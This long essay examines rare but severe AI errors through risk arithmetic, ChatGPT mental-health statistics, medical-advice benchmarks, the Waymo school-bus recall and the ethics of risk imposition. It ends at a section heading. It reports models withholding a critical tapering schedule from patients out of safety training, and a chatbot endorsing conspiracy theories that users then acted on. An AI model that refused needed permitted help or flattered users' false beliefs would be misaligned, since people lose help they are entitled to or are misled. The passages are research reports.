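# Rare but severe errors of AI systems in high-stakes uses: their moral weight, their measurement and the duty to disclose them

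## What makes a rare error serious: probability, severity and scale

A severe error of an AI system is a wrong output or action that can lead to death, serious injury or a comparable irreversible loss. For example, software that reads X-rays may miss a tumour, a driverless car may fail to detect a person lying in the road, or a chatbot may give a dangerous answer to someone who is thinking of suicide. In well-made systems such errors are rare, and most users will never encounter one. But hundreds of millions of people now use the same software, and at that scale even a tiny probability of a fatal error can mean a death every week. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from safety engineering, which developed around aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery.

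### From error to harm

The textbook chapter *Safety* explains the basic terms with the example of a delivery robot that drives along the pavement. If the robot's software fails to recognise a pedestrian, that is an error. If the robot is also going too fast, it is in a hazard, which is a state of a system that can lead to harm if circumstances are unfavourable. Usually no harm follows, because the pedestrian steps aside or was walking the other way, and nobody learns that anything went wrong. An accident is an unplanned event in which harm does follow, and its severity is how bad that harm is, from a bruised shin to a death.

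Exposure is the number of uses, hours, miles or people over which an error can occur. For the robot, it might be the miles it drives among pedestrians. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and engineers commonly multiply the two. According to *Safety*, they seldom need exact values, because rough grades such as "very unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough to decide which hazard to deal with first.

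With numbers, though, the idea becomes easier to handle. Say a system can go wrong in several ways, the first with probability p₁ per use and harm s₁, the second with p₂ and s₂, and so on. Over n uses the expected harm is

n × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …).

Some terms in that sum combine a very small probability with an enormous harm. Tail risk is the part of the total that comes from these rarest and worst outcomes. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) holds that any competent risk management has to consider such events. They matter in the formula because a term is negligible only if p times s is small, and a small p alone does not guarantee that.

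Multiplying probability by severity hides the difference between a likely, smaller harm and an unlikely, larger one. Ten certain deaths and a 1% chance of a thousand deaths both give an expected ten deaths, but few hospital managers would regard them as the same problem. The difference matters for software because a flaw shared by every copy of a system can cause one large accident instead of scattered small ones.

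### Why accuracy says little about danger

Developers usually report a system's performance as its accuracy, the share of its outputs that are correct. Accuracy gives every error the same weight.

Suppose two programs sort messages from patients at a clinic, and each is used 100,000 times. Program A is 99% accurate. It makes 1,000 errors, all of which send a message to the wrong desk, where a clerk forwards it. Program B is 99.9% accurate and makes only 100 errors. Ninety of these are the same harmless misrouting. In the other ten, or one use in 10,000, a patient having a heart attack gets a reply to wait until Monday, and dies. B is ten times better by the usual measure, error rate, even though its errors kill ten people and A's kill none.

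B spares the clinic 910 trivial errors but causes ten deaths. For B to be the better choice, each trivial error would have to be about a ninetieth as bad as a death, and nobody thinks that of a message sent to the wrong desk. If the developer found and removed the fatal flaw, B's accuracy would barely change, rising from 99.90% to 99.91%.

*Safety* acknowledges that a more accurate model gives accidents fewer chances to happen. But it argues that accuracy is part of reliability, which is how often a component does what it should, and that people in industry and research keep treating it as safety. The chapter borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent.

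The same chapter argues that a model by itself cannot be unsafe, since harm arises only when the software is used in the world. The same wrong drug dose in a chatbot's answer is a minor flaw if a novelist asked for it and possibly fatal if a nurse did. Developers therefore cannot judge how severe a system's errors are from its outputs alone. They also need to know who uses the system and for what.

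### What a million uses do to a small probability

Suppose each use of a system has the same probability p of a severe failure. One use then goes well with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent of one another, like separate throws of a die, two in a row go well with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The only alternative to "all n go well" is "at least one fails", so

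probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The expected number of failures, meaning the average over many runs of n uses, is np, even if the uses are not independent.

Now let p be one in a million. As a figure for a single use this sounds close to perfect.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,650 (one person, ten uses a day for a year) | 0.004 | 0.4% |
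| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million (one day of a busy service) | 1 | 63% |
| 7 million (a week of it) | 7 | 99.9% |
| 365 million (a year of it) | 365 | practically certain |

When a system averages one failure a day, about 37% of days pass without a failure, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) covers the same case and approximates the chance of at least one harmful output in a day as np, the expected number of such outputs, which is 1. This approximation is good when np is far below 1, with a relative error of about half a per cent at np = 0.01, but at np = 1 it gives a probability of 100% instead of 63%. The difference doesn't matter to a company that plans to run the service for more than a few days, because at least one failure is then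 almost certain.

In the table's first row, someone who asks the system ten questions a day for a year has roughly one chance in 270 of seeing it fail severely. Her own experience will almost certainly give her good reason to call it completely reliable. The operator of the same system, with the same p but a million uses a day, can expect 365 severe failures in that year. Even long personal experience is therefore very weak evidence about rare failures, and so is the satisfaction of ordinary customers.

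A million uses a day is also modest. Angell and colleagues describe language models that receive billions of queries daily, and at one billion a day the same p gives a thousand failures a day. Their experiments show the effect of repetition. They put 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their bank details, to Llama-3.1-8B, a freely downloadable model that its developer had trained to behave safely. When they took one answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they raised n to 10,000 answers per request, with the model unchanged, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Many of those answers would fall well short of a severe error as defined above, and they occur only if someone makes a harmful request.

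### ChatGPT and users in crisis

The p in the formula is an average over all uses, but an error could kill someone in very few uses of a general-purpose chatbot. Applying the formula to an actual service therefore requires knowing how often dangerous occasions arise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives figures for one kind of occasion. It estimates the share of ChatGPT's users in a given week who show signs of a mental health crisis or of an unhealthy attachment. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these shares into numbers of people using a figure of 800 million weekly users.

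| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The message share in the top row includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the user share beside it does not.

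OpenAI's later updates contain no new shares. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026), from February, puts ChatGPT at more than 900 million weekly users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026), from May, gives only relative gains, for instance that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". That could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% of responses unsafe, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% unsafe. The newest user count is in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), from September, which reports that OpenAI's products together reach more than one billion people a week. If the 2025 shares still held, and held across all those products, about 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania,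 but both of those assumptions are large.

These are rates of risky conversations, not of errors. A person who tells ChatGPT about a plan to end his life may get an excellent answer, and may well have had the plan before he opened the app. Platformer compares the numbers with a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, which makes 0.15% of users look unsurprising. In safety engineering terms, the shares measure exposure, meaning how many people each week could be subject to a severe error if they got a bad answer.

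These shares are unreliable even as measures of exposure, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when the thing being counted is rare. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test correctly classifies 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, then among a million people it will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are well. A detector that wrongly flagged seven ordinary users in 10,000 would produce the whole psychosis figure even if there were no real cases. Missed cases would have the opposite effect, making the figure too low. OpenAI calls the shares its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially.

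If these figures are accurate and ChatGPT responds badly to 1% of the people who show signs of suicidal planning, it fails 12,000 people a week. At a failure rate of 0.1% it fails 1,200, and at 0.01% it fails 120. The 12,000 are 0.0015% of all 800 million users. If the service failed only those people, its developer could truthfully advertise that it served 99.9985% of its users well that week.

An error rate of 1% is a defensible guess to calculate with, but published test results don't settle it, and the true rate could be some way above or below it. OpenAI scored its then-current GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with the company's own standards on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. It chose those conversations because they were likely to cause errors, and it says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million would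 be a mistake. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in December 2025 that its three latest models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In test conversations that ran over many messages, two of the three did so 86% and 78% of the time. Anthropic wrote many of the scenarios itself and ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the product.

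Not every bad response leads to a death. The number of people harmed depends on four factors: the number of users, the share of them in danger, the share of those who get a bad response, and the share of these whom the response then harms. OpenAI publishes the first and estimates the second. The third is known only from deliberately difficult tests, and OpenAI gives no figure for the fourth. A California court has coordinated a number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, which may bring out some of the evidence. But lawsuits establish what happened to particular people and do not show how often such harm occurs.

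Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude and looked, among other things, for those that could leave a user with a distorted picture of reality. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the rate of severe cases at roughly one in 1,300. The Decoder, a news site, estimated that this would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day at ChatGPT's scale, assuming that people use the two products alike. These figures count conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, whether or not they did. But the researchers also found some users who had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others who regretted sending messages it had drafted.

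They also found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to mislead or disempower the user got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. User complaints would therefore have been a poor way for a developer to find these conversations.

Suppose a developer reduces the number of people its chatbot gravely harms to twelve a week, out of a billion who mostly benefit. Reducing the probability of harm does not settle the moral question of whether the developer may keep exposing everyone to that risk. It is also hard to establish that the number is twelve and not 1,200, because the failures are so rare and the people harmed may rate the system highly. If the developer knows the number, or knows only that it cannot tell, it has to decide what it owes the users, doctors and regulators who see only the 99.9985% figure.

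## Errors that averages hide and that people would not make

The formula for the chance of at least one failure assumed that every use of a system has the same small probability of failure and that one failure does not make another more likely. Real systems violate both assumptions in ways that an average error rate does not show. Their errors may fall mostly on a small group of people, and a flaw in software that runs on thousands of machines can produce the same error on all of them in the same week. Some systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and the average does not show these either, because nobody thinks to test for them.

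### Errors that fall on a small group

If a program reads scans from 100,000 patients, 200 of whom have a rare and dangerous disease, and gets only those 200 wrong, its accuracy is 99.8%.

Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, argue that the usual way of training medical AI makes this result more likely. Their opening example is a real patient, a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after she took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. Her doctors eventually suspected a very rare reaction to the drug. The hospital's AI early-warning system never raised an alert. It had been trained mostly on cases of lung failure after sepsis, pneumonia and injury, and it relied heavily on signs she did not have, such as positive blood cultures.

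Their argument concerns what training optimises. A developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, step by step, to make its average loss as small as possible, where loss is a score for how wrong an answer is. If a share π of patients have the rare form of a disease, then

average loss = (1 − π) × loss on common cases + π × loss on rare cases.

When rare cases make up 0.1% of the data, an improvement on the common cases counts 999 times as much as an equal improvement on the rare ones. Azhir and colleagues conclude that as the share of rare cases approaches zero, training produces a "majority-phenotype machine", a model of the typical patient.

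A toy example shows why this can happen and when it doesn't. Suppose a program has to recommend a single dose for everyone, and 99% of patients need 10 mg while 1% need 2 mg. If the loss is the square of the error, the best single dose is 9.92 mg, which is almost exactly right for most patients but nearly five times what the rare patients need. If the program also has a blood test that tells the two groups apart, it can recommend 10 mg to one and 2 mg to the other, and the average loss falls to zero even though the second group is still rare.

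Averaging hurts rare patients only when the model cannot tell them from the others, is too simple to fit both groups, or has too few examples to learn from. The paper goes too far in treating the harm as a mathematical necessity. Its central inequality, which caps the pull of rare cases on training at π/(1 − π) times the pull of common ones, does not hold in general. At 9.92 mg, each rare patient pulls the dose 99 times as hard as each common patient, because the error is 99 times larger, and the total pulls of the two groups are equal. The total pulls always balance when training settles at a minimum.

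The shortage of examples is the harder problem. If the early-warning system's training data contained no Bactrim reactions, reweighting that data could not have helped the 23-year-old.

The paper supports its claim with clinical examples, though some of the groups are not very rare, such as the 10–15% of patients with a common type of lung cancer whose tumours carry a particular mutation. Its practical proposal, which is stronger than its mathematics, is that developers report a "rare case performance gap", the performance on common cases minus the performance on rare ones. For the imaginary scan reader, the gap would be 100 percentage points. The paper also warns of a reverse fallacy, in which a developer improves results for rare patients but makes them unacceptably worse for everyone else. It proposes giving rare cases extra weight in training only while performance on common cases stays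 above a set baseline. A committee of clinicians, patients' representatives, economists and ethicists would choose the weight.

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tests how far the problem is avoidable. It put clinical questions to six language models in English and in Hausa, a West African language that has tens of millions of speakers but is rare in training data. All six answered competently in English. The smaller models did worse in Hausa, but the one frontier model kept to the same standard. The study covers only 128 responses, and the two Hausa speakers who scored them had no clinical qualification. Still, the pattern fits the dose example, since a more capable model served the neglected group without failing the favoured one.

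### Correlated errors: Waymo and the school buses

Correlated errors are errors that many copies of one system make together because they share a flaw. Suppose each of 3,000 driverless cars has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given morning. If the cars err independently, about 30 misbehave each morning, and the number almost always lies between 15 and 45. If they share a flaw that some condition triggers on one morning in a hundred, the average is still 30 a morning, but all 3,000 cars misbehave on that one morning and none do on the other 99.

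In 2025, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, issued a recall because its cars might drive past stopped school buses. Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the flaw.

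In a November 2025 letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one of them, a car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

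Waymo's own monitoring had caught the first known case on 22 September. The company installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December, reporting 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin district complained that five violations came after a letter of reassurance dated 5 November. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because it did not reach every car until 17 November.

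Later violations are harder to explain away. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo spent four hours in early December testing two cars around seven of the district's buses in a parking lot, and that more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the most recent to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and puts the total at 24.

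The January case shouldn't count as simply another instance of the September flaw, because its cause was at least partly different. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

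On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked, which is not a finding that it failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction was supposedly complete. A blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), says the total number of incidents is confidential. The post also includes Waymo's reply that the company has had no citations since March.

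Human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses far more often than Waymo's cars in absolute terms. FOX 7 Austin reports that the district issued more than 7,000 violations in the same school year, of which Waymo's 24 were about a third of one per cent. But roughly 98% of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again. Comparing repeat violations is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets many more buses than any one driver. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each kind of driver met. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo told reporters that its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

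The company also says that, overall, its vehicles have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if this is true, crash statistics would have revealed the school bus flaw only after it had hurt someone, because passing a stopped bus is dangerous but usually harms no one.

A large advantage of shared software is that one update can correct every car. Waymo changed the behaviour of all its cars in twelve days, which no city can do with its human drivers. But a bad update can also reach every car within weeks.

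### Strange errors

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers call such a deliberately altered input an adversarial example. A related idea is the strange error, which can occur without tampering. It is caused by features of the input that people do not notice or think irrelevant, and it would strike anyone who knew the right answer as wildly wrong. The ImageNet-A dataset contains many unaltered photographs that cause strange errors.

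A system can make a radical mistake only if it has many possible answers to choose from. A program that only reports whether a tumour is present can be wrong, but not radically wrong. One that picks among hundreds of neurological diseases might, for instance, read a scan of a brain tumour as meningitis because of some pattern that no radiologist would look at. People order possible answers by similarity, so their wrong answers tend to be similar to the right one. A trained network may order the same answers quite differently, so its wrong answers may seem bizarre to people.

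The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger, who sorts photographs of cubes from photographs of other things. Roger is almost always right, but once in a while he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that a single answer like this should shake our confidence that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are well founded, even though it barely changes his score.

Medicine raises the same problem. An oncologist says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and an AI system with the same data says that she isn't. The oncologist has been right 950 times in 1,000 and the AI 990 times. Reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified to the degree that the process behind it usually gets things right, favours the AI. The argument against letting the error rates decide goes like this:

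1. How far a source justifies a belief depends on what kinds of mistakes it is liable to make, as well as on how often it makes them.
2. An error rate counts mistakes and contains no information about their kind or size.
3. With human experts this omission does little damage. We know roughly what human mistakes look like, because we make them ourselves.
4. With a machine-learning system we lack that background knowledge, and its rare mistakes may be of a kind that nobody would expect.
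5. Therefore 990 against 950 does not by itself settle whom to believe.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise. The example of Roger makes that premise attractive, but a reliabilist can reply that Roger is still an excellent judge of cubes who occasionally says something silly. The numbers in the medical example support this reply. If the oncologist and the AI never err on the same patient, they disagree about 60 patients in 1,000, and the AI is right about 50 of them. If their errors overlap, the AI is right in an even larger share of their disagreements. Someone who knows only the two error rates should therefore consider the AI at least five times as likely to be right when the two disagree, however odd its mistakes are.

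The AI's ten mistakes could still do more harm than the oncologist's fifty, as with the two programs at the clinic, so the argument is more convincing about what to do than about what to believe. Chemotherapy eligibility is also an awkward example for the argument, because a yes-or-no question leaves no room for a radical answer.

Humphreys suggested calling a model reliable only if no input could push its answer further than a fixed distance from the truth, with experts judging how far apart the possible answers are. A hospital rule based on this standard would ban any system that exceeded the limit. No finite set of tests could prove that a system complies, since an untested input might still break the limit. The rule might also ban the better system. Suppose the oncologist's fifty near misses cause five deaths per 1,000 patients, while the AI's ten mistakes, one of them bizarre enough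 to break the limit, cause two. Banning the AI would then lead to three more deaths per 1,000 patients.

This objection looks right. Strangeness makes an error hard to predict, which may matter in deciding who is to blame, but it does not make the error more harmful. Some bizarre errors are easier to catch. A doctor will look again if told that an X-ray shows a hippopotamus, but may accept a wrong diagnosis that is plausible.

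Most of the evidence for strange errors comes from image classifiers of the 2010s, but speech recognition provides an example closer to medical practice. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, examined OpenAI's transcription software Whisper, versions of which were already in use for medical notes. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions included something explicitly harmful, such as violence. When one speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, the transcript added that he had killed a number of people. The researchers suspected that pauses in speech, which a human typist would ignore, were one trigger. They tested Whisper in 2023, so the 1% figure does not describe current software.

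### Severe errors in medical advice

Tests of language models that give medical advice have mostly found more ordinary errors. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real cases in which a doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect the patients' identities. They listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases, and three physicians independently rated each action for benefit and harm. A model made a severe error if it recommended or omitted an action and all three physicians considered that choice severely harmful.

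The paper's 2026 version reports on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test.

The study establishes that systems with excellent examination scores differ almost ninefold in how often they make an omission or recommendation that specialists consider gravely dangerous. The figures do not mean that a quarter of patients would come to severe harm, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real clinical events. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, and the strict automatic grading often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. An omission also harms the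 patient only if the doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing.

Omitting a test is a very human mistake, so most of these errors are not strange. But one experiment in the study bears on strangeness. For every case, specialists chose ten changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, that should not change the right advice. All the models did worse on the changed versions. This fits the first half of the definition, because details that doctors considered irrelevant affected the answers. It does not settle the second half, because we can't tell from a drop in the average score whether any of the new mistakes were radical.

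*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models cases in which a clinician's reasoning included a harmful suggestion. One version of GPT-5 repeated 59.3% of the suggestions that would do mild harm and 25.9% of those that could kill. The second rate is alarming, but 14 of the 21 models repeated suggestions steadily less often as the harm grew. Their errors roughly followed severity as a person would rank it, which is not what Roger's example would suggest.

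A model's answer can also depend on who asks. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented the same clinical problems as coming from a doctor or from a patient, in 60 preregistered scenarios. In one case a model gave a doctor a schedule for gradually coming off benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly, but withheld it from a patient. Where a model's safety training conflicted with what the patient needed, the model mentioned critical actions 13.1 percentage points less often to patients than to doctors. For other actions there was no significant difference. An average over all users would understate this failure, and a test that used only doctors' questions would miss it.

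Other recent studies give very different rates. *WHBench* (2026) counted answers on women's health that contained any unsafe action or omission, and their share ranged from 12.8% to 90.8% across 22 models. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5–13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies count as unsafe, and some may come from the judges. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites work in which AI judges agreed on absolute scores hardly better than chance, with a coefficient of 0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues checked their automatic grader against three physicians and found that it agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, which is a good reason to give that study's figures more weight.

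Readers also learn little from error rates about what an error looks like to a patient. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South. In one, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for an infant exposed to the active disease, contrary to guidelines. In another, it recommended the herbicide paraquat to an untrained user without mentioning that it is highly toxic or requires protective equipment.

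Doctors make severe errors too, and AI systems often do better in comparisons. In the 2025 version of NOHARM, the best model made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and the worst made 40.1, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. The article also reports that AI systems did better on safety than generalist physicians, but the physician group included only ten internists.

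The 2026 version added a randomised study of 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but these still scored below the plans of many AI systems working alone, partly because the physicians left out good recommendations that the AI had made. The score combines harmful advice with missing advice and gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one. The results therefore suggest that these AI systems wrote better plans overall, but do not show that they make fewer severe errors than doctors.

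*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a similar gain among 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. But they became much worse at resisting wrong advice when it came with a citation.

Wu and colleagues also compared the models with an imaginary doctor who does nothing. Inaction had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they evaluated. Even the model that endangers a quarter of patients may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but it adds a danger for someone whose doctor would have ordered the right test anyway.

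## Whether it is wrong to expose people to a small chance of grave harm

Suppose a health service screens a million people for a dangerous disease. Its doctors miss 20 cases, and those 20 patients die. An AI tool would miss only 10 cases, and those 10 patients would die, but doctors would have found the disease in 8 of them.

| | Tool finds the disease | Tool misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor finds it** | everyone else who has the disease | 8 |
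| **Doctor misses it** | 18 | 2 |

If the service replaces its doctors with the tool, 18 people live who would have died, and 8 die who would have lived. The other two die either way. Nobody can tell in advance who these people are, so as far as anyone knows, each patient's risk of a fatal miss falls from 20 in a million to 10 in a million. Only two patients would die if a doctor and the tool both read every scan, but we assume the service has too few doctors for that.

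Replacing the doctors is a case of risk imposition, or exposing other people to a chance of harm. For a long time moral philosophers paid little attention to it. They judged acts with known outcomes and left uncertainty to decision theory, the study of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) casts doubt on this division. Throwing a brick from a tall building at someone below is a different act from throwing it without looking, and a calculation of probabilities does not obviously capture the moral difference.

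### The expected-harm rule

The simplest answer is to add up the expected harm to everyone affected and choose the act with the lowest total. The doctors' total is 20 deaths and the tool's is 10, so the service should switch. Eight of the ten are new victims, but this does not change the total.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) gives the usual defence of choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths, which is that doing so reduces actual deaths in the long run. For example, a region might expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Luck largely evens out over so many separate accidents, so a government that makes seat belts compulsory will almost certainly see fewer deaths. Anyone who wants fewer people to die therefore has good reason to follow the rule.

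The defence works for the tool if the service is large. If 18 and 8 are averages and the cases are independent, the tool will do worse than the doctors in only about 2% of groups of a million patients. In a clinic with 10,000 patients, though, there is a 77% chance that the switch makes no difference to any patient.

John Harsanyi offered a different defence. He imagined people choosing the rules of a society before they know who they will be in it. If each of them assumes an equal chance of being anyone, they will all choose the rules with the best expected result. John Rawls imagined a similar choice in which people do not know the probabilities, and concluded that they would choose the rules that make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls's rule cannot decide between the two screening policies, because the worst position under both is that of a patient who dies.

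The long-run defence of minimising expected deaths is weakest for rare disasters and stronger for fatal misreadings that happen regularly in small numbers. Hansson compares a 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 50 people with a 10% chance of one that kills a single person. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, so the rule favours the first. But if someone faces this choice only once, luck has no chance to even out. A defender can reply that the choice is one of a large bundle of similar decisions, and following the rule in all of them will minimise deaths overall. Hansson partly accepts this, but objects that the results may depend on how the decisions are bundled. For example, protecting workers from radiation may get one priority among radiation problems and another among workplace problems. And some harms, such as a nuclear war, are so large that no bundle could average them out.

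### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it

The sum also leaves out how a risk is spread among people. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical plant and only one repairman can stop it. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. If the plant releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so following the rule means sending in the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse, because sending him in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

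A defender of the rule can fairly answer that nine extra deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of fairness to one man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version that is harder to answer, in which the choice is between a 90% risk of death for one person and a 1% risk for each of a hundred people. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1. Spreading the risk is fairer and adds a tenth of an expected death, and it is hard to believe that fairness could never justify that increase.

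In the screening example, the switch halves everyone's risk, so nobody has this kind of complaint. But a trained system's errors may fall mostly on a small group. Suppose that all eight new victims come from 20,000 patients whose scans are unusual for the software, and that doctors never miss the disease in this group. The switch then raises these patients' risk from zero to 1 in 2,500, while the risk for the other 980,000 falls from about 20 in a million to about 2 in a million. The total is still ten deaths, so the switch is still justified under the expected-harm rule.

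If the service knows who the 20,000 are, it should have doctors read their scans, which are only 2% of the total. Two people would then die instead of ten. The hard case is when the group exists but nobody has identified it.

Consent may justify some risks, since most people are allowed to take risks with their own lives. A screening service can ask its patients, and a patient who knows both figures may well choose the tool. But asking for consent doesn't work for most other risks. If every driver needed the agreement of everyone she might run over, any resident could stop all the traffic in town. Hansson expects that universal vetoes of this kind would produce "a society of stalemates". McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), starts from the more moderate position that some risks need the exposed person's consent and others do not.

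It also matters whether the people at risk use the technology. Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that when a driverless car cannot avoid an accident, the greater chance of harm should by default fall on its user, who chose to bring the danger onto the road, and not on an innocent outsider. If the 18 people saved were passengers and the 8 killed were pedestrians, Kauppinen would weigh the overall reduction of ten deaths against the greater injustice of the harm that remained.

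Rights seem to protect the eight, but they are hard to apply to small probabilities. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how probable a violation of someone's rights must be before risking it is itself a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive. The alternative is to count only chances above some limit, but the idea of a right doesn't tell us where to set it, though regulators do set numerical limits. Nozick pointed out that the rights tradition has no minimum for harms that are certain, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

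Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions and asks when other considerations override it. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

1. *A risk is acceptable if a greater benefit outweighs it.* This lets one person be put in danger for someone else's profit.
2. *The greater benefit must go to the person exposed.* This would ban most traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip to the shops.
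3. *People may also exchange the same risk, if each gains from the exchange.* I may endanger you by driving if you may endanger me by driving. But a person who lives near one factory and buys the products of another is exchanging different risks.
4. *The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.* This covers the factories. It also permits a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be with no society at all.
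5. *The system must also be fair.* Each exposed person is entitled to a fair share of its advantages.

Hansson's final condition is that exposure must be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". If the eight could be anyone, the tool easily meets this condition, and it meets even the second rule, because each patient's own risk falls. If they come from the 20,000, the tool fails the condition unless those patients gain enough from the rest of the system, for example from shorter waits for other treatment.

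The condition is vague about what counts as the system, and Hansson calls it preliminary. His own objection about bundles applies to it. A hospital that wants to keep the tool can describe the system as the whole of medicine, from which nearly everyone benefits, while a critic can describe it as this one screening programme. Even so, the condition requires the hospital to give a reason for exposing each particular patient, and showing that the tool does more good than harm overall is not enough.

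### A small complaint from everyone or a large one from someone

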